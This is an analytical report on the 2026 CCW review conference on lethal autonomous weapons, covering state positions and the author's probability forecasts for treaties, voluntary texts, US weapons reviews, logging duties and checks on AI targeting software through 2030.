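The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The experts had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Most governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but they disagreed about how long the negotiations should take. A few powerful states did not want a treaty.

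Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal, which was to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on the subject, proposed two years of work towards a protocol, and the United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text. Britain, France and Germany looked for a position in between. Britain had said in September that it wanted a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus of the experts' report.

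Jurist reports that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that it wanted a new mandate for the expert group, which should "remain a forum for discussions", and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It also accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but it wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, which would make any requirement for human control almost impossible to break.

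On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference told the expert group to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference adopted Peru's timetable but not its goal. The Guardian blamed Russian objections for the failure to agree on a treaty mandate, while Jurist also names the United States. Both countries had reasons to prefer this result, since neither has to accept a binding text at the end.

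At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its members. The count of 98 is larger partly because it includes states that are only open to the idea. Because decisions require consensus, neither majority could carry one.

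Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it delayed a ban on weapons that target people.

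The Swiss were right about the procedure, because no president can overrule an objection. Their claim of a significant step rests on a small change of wording, from a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" to a mandate to write the instrument. That goes a little further than the discussion forum Russia had wanted. But Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle what the experts had left open, and the question of legal form was already unresolved in 2023. The ICRC's criticism is therefore stronger on substance than the Swiss claim, though it is hard to see what else the presidency could have obtained that night.

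### Which positions are older than the wars

Much of the text's content predates most of the fighting. The eleven guiding principles of 2019, which SIPRI reproduces, open by affirming that international law applies to these weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records that by May 2023 the experts had agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. That was five months before the war in Gaza began and at least a year before AI guidance became common on Ukrainian drones.

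The exception for targets that people have chosen fits the drones with terminal guidance used in Ukraine, but it predates their use there. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a US statement to the experts that September, treated separately the cases in which an operator had not intended to strike "a specific target or group of targets". The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons had made much the same distinction. There is no sign that Ukraine or Russia wrote the exception, though both now benefit from it on a huge scale.

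The main opponents also describe their views as settled. Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position on regulation "remains unchanged", and Türkiye called its opposition to a binding instrument consistent. The American position, however, had hardened over the past six months, a senior diplomat told Reuters in early September 2026. That period began at about the same time as the war with Iran, in which American forces were relying on AI to find targets. The war may not explain the change, because the administration had already voted against the Assembly's resolution in November 2025, before the war began, and its delegates in Geneva argued from treaty law without citing the campaign.

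The removal of the restriction to military objectives by nature is the change in the text most likely to have come from wartime use. Drone crews in Ukraine hunt vans, cars and motorcycles that are lawful targets only while soldiers use them, and the old wording would have kept autonomous drones from attacking nearly all of these. The restriction was removed while both armies were giving their drones more autonomy. The war's influence is plausible but unproven, because the ICRC's paper does not name the states that wanted the restriction removed, and an army with no experience of Ukraine could also have objected to so strict a limit.

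The wars' influence is easier to see in the case for acting soon. Human Rights Watch based its appeal in September on growing reports that armies were already using autonomous weapons. In a joint appeal on 25 August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC cited a duty to people "already suffering the consequences of today's conflicts". Before 2020, campaigners had to argue from what such weapons might do one day. Arguing from current wars has helped to gather signatures, but it did not save the provisions on reliability or traceability, even though the wars supplied the best reasons for them.

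Armenia, whose forces had suffered heavily from Azerbaijan's imported drones, came closest to asking for a rule that reflected its own experience. On the morning of 3 September, the chair removed the only paragraph on transfers. Armenia's delegate told the experts later that day that the country considered the responsible transfer of military technology with autonomous functions important, and would have welcomed wording on the risk that such systems are diverted to other users. The delegate did not mention the war. Armenia is not a party to the convention, so it could not block the report to get the paragraph back.

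## Oversight standards to 2030: a forecast

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons will run until the end of 2028, but other standards do not depend on them. A group of governments can make a treaty without Russia and the United States. Any army can also tighten its weapons reviews, record how software chose a target, or require officers to check the software's recommendations properly.

The table gives the author's estimates of the chance that each standard will exist at the end of 2030, with a best guess in brackets. An international text counts once states adopt it, even if it has not entered into force. A national rule counts if at least one of the United States, Russia, Israel, Ukraine and Türkiye has made it public and binding on its own forces.

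| Standard | Position in December 2026 | Author's estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding CCW protocol | Experts drafting; legal form undecided | 2–8% (5%) | Russia and the United States can each block it |
| Treaty outside the CCW | No negotiations under way | 10–30% (20%) | Earlier processes were fast, but supporters may wait until 2028 |
| Non-binding CCW instrument | Experts drafting; legal form undecided | 25–50% (40%) | The United States prefers one; Russia may still obstruct it |
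| Stricter weapons reviews | US policy under revision | 20–40% (30%) | Current US policy favours speed |
| Duty to log target selection | In a US Senate draft | 30–60% (45%) | Armies need the data themselves |
| Minimum check on recommended targets | No public rule | 5–15% (10%) | The states that use this software gain from a free hand |

There will probably be no treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2030. If the two treaty forecasts are independent, the chance of no treaty is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

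### A binding protocol under the CCW

The convention's own record gives a starting point. In the 46 years since 1980, its parties have adopted three new or amended protocols: on blinding lasers in 1995, mines in 1996 and explosive remnants of war in 2003. If protocols arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of another in the four years to the end of 2030 is:

- Average rate: 3 ÷ 46 = 0.065 a year
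- Expected number in four years: 4 × 0.065 = 0.26
- Chance of at least one: 1 − e^(−0.26) = 23%

The term e^(−0.26) is the chance that an event expected 0.26 times does not happen at all.

A steady rate is hard to believe in, because all three protocols came within eight years and there has been none since. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating a chance from a short record, can be applied to the barren period alone. It begins by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely and then adjusts for what happened. After 23 years without a protocol, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/25. If that year fails too, the chance falls to 1/26, then 1/27, then 1/28. The chance that all four years fail is:

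24/25 × 25/26 × 26/27 × 27/28 = 24/28 = 86%

That leaves about 14% for a protocol. This estimate is biased low because the count starts just after a success. The first method is biased high because it counts the 1995 and 1996 protocols separately, though both came out of the same review conference. Counting them as one event lowers its estimate from 23% to 16%. About 15% is a fair base rate for a weapon about which nothing else is known.

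States have a text and a timetable, and the undecided legal form need not prevent a binding agreement. In December 2002 the parties told experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war without settling its legal status, and within a year they had a binding protocol. Two later efforts, on anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions, collapsed in 2006 and 2011. One success in three attempts is better than the base rate, but the big military powers consented to the one that succeeded.

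The new mandate is also a weaker sign than it looks. It requires the experts to "elaborate" an instrument, but the 2021 mandate already required them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties changed the task to formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Over five years, the parties have defined more precisely what the experts are to produce, but they have not committed to making it law.

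Russia's conduct in November is the main reason for a forecast well below 15%. Løvold's (2026) reconstruction of the last night, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the majority had given up its demand for a treaty mandate by about 2 a.m. The draft text left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia had also blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of procedure. The same tactics could use up days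 of the 2027 session.

Türkiye, like Russia, opposes a binding instrument. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different American government could attend the 2029 and 2030 annual meetings, but the Biden administration also preferred voluntary measures.

The author's estimate multiplies three guesses:

- Russia accepts a binding text by the end of 2030: 15%
- The United States then accepts it too: 50%
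- The remaining parties agree and finish in time: 60%

0.15 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.5%, or roughly 5%

The first guess matters most, and if it were 30%, the answer would be 9%. A protocol that did pass would probably add few new rules. According to Løvold, by the Thursday of the November conference the draft mandate described a protocol that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Russia and the United States could accept such a protocol because it would require almost nothing new of them.

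The majority has one procedural option left. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65. By Human Rights Watch's count in September, 70 parties wanted to move to negotiations, which is enough in principle. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt any new protocol "in the same manner as the Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980, and opponents would insist on the same rule at the new conference. Some of the 70 may also want negotiations only if the major powers take part. Article 8 is therefore more useful as a threat than as a route to a protocol, and adds perhaps one percentage point to the forecast.

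Published predictions are mostly verbal, with few percentages to compare with these. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, expects the November decision to "drag out discussions for years". The Swiss presidency is more hopeful, describing a "significant step forward". An estimate of 5% is much closer to Tegmark's view of Geneva. A treaty could still be agreed elsewhere, because supporters of weapons treaties have negotiated outside the CCW before.

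### A treaty without the CCW

Two groups of governments became frustrated with the convention and made treaties outside it. A third treaty, on nuclear weapons, shows how quickly the General Assembly can act once it decides to hold a conference.

| Treaty | What set it off | Launch | Text adopted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | CCW restricted mines but did not ban them, May 1996 | October 1996 | September 1997 | 11 months |
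| Cluster munitions | CCW review conference refused a negotiating mandate, November 2006 | February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 months |
| Nuclear weapons | Assembly voted for a conference | December 2016 | July 2017 | 7 months |

The cluster munitions case closely resembles the present one. In November 2006 a CCW review conference ended without the mandate that most campaigners wanted. Norway immediately announced that it would host talks for willing states, and three months later 46 governments meeting in Oslo endorsed the aim of a treaty. If the Geneva experts fail and states launch a similar process in early 2029, it would produce a text in the spring of 2030 at the same pace.

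All three processes succeeded once they had started, so the harder question is whether anyone will start another. Løvold thinks states that want rules will "now have to pursue them elsewhere". Rauf, more cautiously, told Deen that it depends on what the experts produce in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority is willing to act. Rauf's view seems the better one, because the pro-treaty governments have just accepted a two-year mandate and many would find it awkward to abandon it after a few months.

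The seven states that wanted a treaty within a year are the obvious group to lead the talks. They planned 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Among them, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico helped to lead the campaign for the nuclear ban, and Belgium was the first country to outlaw both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Belgium had also warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. But none of the seven has publicly offered to host and pay for the talks, as Canada and Norway did for earlier weapons treaties.

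Support is wide enough for a respectable treaty. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in November compare with 122 that signed the mine ban in December 1997 and 94 that signed the cluster munitions convention in December 2008. The campaign also counts 130 countries that have at some time expressed support for a binding instrument, but that is a looser measure. So is the vote in the General Assembly's First Committee on 29 October 2026, when 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, five opposed it (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would lose some of these votes, because the resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", and the Baltic states and Romania began supporting it only after it stopped favouring talks in New York.

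Britain, France and Germany would be the hardest countries to win over and the most useful. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, with similar results in France and Germany. Supporting a treaty in a poll requires no sacrifice, and respondents weren't asked what they would give up if Russia stayed out. All three governments looked for a compromise in November and are buying drones with Ukraine in mind. When the landmine ban was agreed in 1997, by contrast, many officers already thought that mines were of little use.

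The author estimates a 40% chance that a process will launch early enough to finish, in practice by the summer of 2029, and a 50% chance that such a process would produce an adopted text by the end of 2030. The overall chance of an adopted text by then is therefore 20%. The 50% estimate is well below the record of the three earlier processes, which all produced a text, because a launch in 2029 would leave so little time.

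Earlier weapons bans offer mixed evidence on whether such a treaty would matter without the main users. The United States never joined the mine ban, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and legal trade in them all but ended. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016. These changes came from stigma and lost customers rather than legal duty. War then reversed some of these changes. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

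Stigma would have less effect here, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone chose its own target. A treaty would have more effect through its own members, which could refuse to buy or export drones that select people as targets, stop their companies from supplying cameras and chips for such drones, and require human control in joint operations. If a manufacturer sells mainly to Europe, these measures could determine whether its drones start in a mode that requires human control. The treaty would do very little to protect people within range of a Russian V2U drone.

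### Voluntary texts

A non-binding instrument has a much better chance in Geneva than a binding one because the United States asked for one that is non-binding. Even Türkiye told the experts that a document could serve as "a framework capturing areas of convergence among states", according to the United Nations transcript. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles that were also non-binding.

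The author's estimate stays at 40% for two reasons. First, Russia refused in November to negotiate even an instrument of uncertain status, so it may prefer talks that produce no text. Second, treaty supporters can also block a text, as they did in 2011, when about 50 states rejected a US-backed CCW protocol on cluster munitions because it was weaker than the convention that many of them had already joined. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources". If that view prevails in 2028, the experts could finish without a text.

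Outside the UN, voluntary commitments have been losing support. The main series of these commitments comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands in 2023.

| Summit | Governments endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 on Spain's later list | No | No |

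Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report, says that only 35 of the 85 countries at the last summit signed the joint declaration there. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. It also encourages governments to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to share. A few more countries endorsed it later, and RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40. RSIS doubts there will be another summit and adds that any future meeting would need to do more than produce documents.

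Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Ukraine, Türkiye and Armenia as signatories, but not Russia, Israel, Azerbaijan or Libya. Poland and the three Baltic states are also missing. Ukraine endorsed human responsibility for AI weapons three months after it declined to vote on the UN resolution about autonomous weapons. These positions are consistent because principles of this sort don't restrict any drone Ukraine flies.

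The other voluntary text is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Washington launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It asks them to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems throughout their service and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. Unlike the Geneva draft, it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Nobody checks compliance, and the US government is unlikely to spend much effort recruiting others after refusing to sign at A Coruña.

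### Weapons reviews

The most developed national rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of weapons with autonomous functions. All of these weapons need testing and a legal review. Fully autonomous ones also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless they fall under an exemption, such as the one for certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Breaking Defense reported, "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

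The extra approval has apparently seldom been needed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, that no weapon had yet required it. Either the Pentagon was developing no lethal autonomous weapons or all those it was developing were exempt. Since the 2023 revision, the Pentagon has declined to discuss individual reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon.

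On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as an order to speed up the use of AI that also revokes some Biden-era restrictions. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published the updated directive.

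Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected within a week. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortens testing or reduces human judgement. The most persuasive part of the letter, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes at length, appeals to military self-interest. If a badly tested weapon killed allied soldiers or local civilians, the host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who understood this could try to trick the weapon into making that mistake.

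In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence act. The framework would write the Pentagon's 2023 review process into law, so that no defence secretary could drop it by memo (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon's independent test office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Republican majority accepted this largely Democratic text, which suggests that support for it isn't purely partisan. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funds by two-thirds, and the House version of the act mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon.

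The author puts the chance that the new directive will be looser than the old one, with more exemptions or faster approval, at about 65%. But annual reviews make a looser directive easier to reverse, and four more are due by the end of 2030, two of them probably under a new president. The estimate for stricter reviews is as high as 30% because of this schedule, the Senate text and the possibility of an embarrassing accident.

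The other four governments add little to it. Ukraine's white paper has no legal force, and Israel does not appear to have published anything comparable to the American directive. Ukraine could change faster than either superpower if it wanted to sell drones to European armies that demand proof of testing, but it is unlikely to slow its own deliveries while the war lasts.

### Records of what the software did

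The Senate draft also requires autonomous weapons to keep "records of target selection data and logic". A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The UN's investigators in Libya had no such records. The Geneva experts dropped traceability from their text three months after the Senate committee acted.

Logging is the most likely of the six standards to be adopted because it serves armies' own interests. Engineers cannot fix a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle unless they know what it detected. Ukraine already collects strike videos to reward its units and train its models. The objections are mostly practical. A cheap drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit its records before impact, and jamming may prevent that. A rule could at least require armies to keep a record of the software version, the settings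 and the orders given before launch, since none of these depends on a radio link.

Governments have reason to resist audits by anyone outside the armed forces, because prosecutors could use the same records that help engineers to convict a commander. The author estimates a chance of under 10% that any of the five governments will let an independent body routinely inspect such logs. An American repository would probably be classified, although members of Congress could ask to see it.

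### Checks on recommended targets

Of the national standards, those for programs such as Lavender and Maven have the worst prospects, even though this software has probably affected more people than autonomous weapons have. The Assembly's separate talks on military AI have no mandate to write rules, and the Geneva draft does not treat this software as a weapon.

To get round this, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole kill chain, meaning the linked software and people that lead from a sensor to a strike, as a weapon system. If the directive adopted that definition, Maven could need the same senior approval as an autonomous drone. The definition fits how these programs work, but it would bring a huge amount of ordinary software under review, so officials told to move faster are unlikely to adopt it.

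A narrower rule would be more realistic, such as one requiring a second source of evidence for each person software identifies as a target. Israel could set a public standard by publishing its directives on examining targets, but courts and journalists could then judge its officers against them. The Pentagon has the same reason to withhold its own directives. A non-binding UN resolution recommending human checks on targeting software is far more likely, at about 50% on the author's estimate, because no single government can block one in the General Assembly.

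### Dates that should change these estimates

| Date | Event | Would raise an estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Congress normally settles the defence act | Senate rules survive: logging to about 65%, reviews to about 45% | House wording prevails |
| March 2027 | First session of the Geneva experts | Russia allows work on a text to begin promptly | Days go on the agenda and speaking rights |
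| August 2027 | Second session | A draft contains prohibitions without square brackets: CCW protocol to about 10% | The draft only restates existing law |
| About September 2027 | First annual review of the US directive | New reviews for software updates | More exemptions |
| October–November 2027 | First Committee vote | The resolution calls for a conference outside the CCW: outside treaty to about 35% | It again defers to Geneva |
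| November 2028 | Experts' mandate ends; US presidential election | States agree on a legal form | Another extension of the talks |
| By mid-2029 | Last practical start for an outside treaty | A government offers to host: outside treaty to about 50% | No host comes forward |

The two sessions in 2027 will be more informative than the formal decisions around them. Negotiators put square brackets around wording that someone has not accepted, and in November bracketed text accumulated within days. If Russia leaves even one prohibition unbracketed in August, its refusal to negotiate was probably a bargaining position. If the experts are still arguing about the agenda by then, governments that want a treaty will have a good reason to leave the CCW before 2028, which would lower the CCW forecast and raise the forecast for a treaty outside it.

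Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are setting up the command that Hegseth proposed two months earlier. The Senate draft would make a similar command responsible for doctrine and joint training. Therefore, before any treaty or directive takes effect, the command's first manual, which may not be public, could settle how much checking American crews do.
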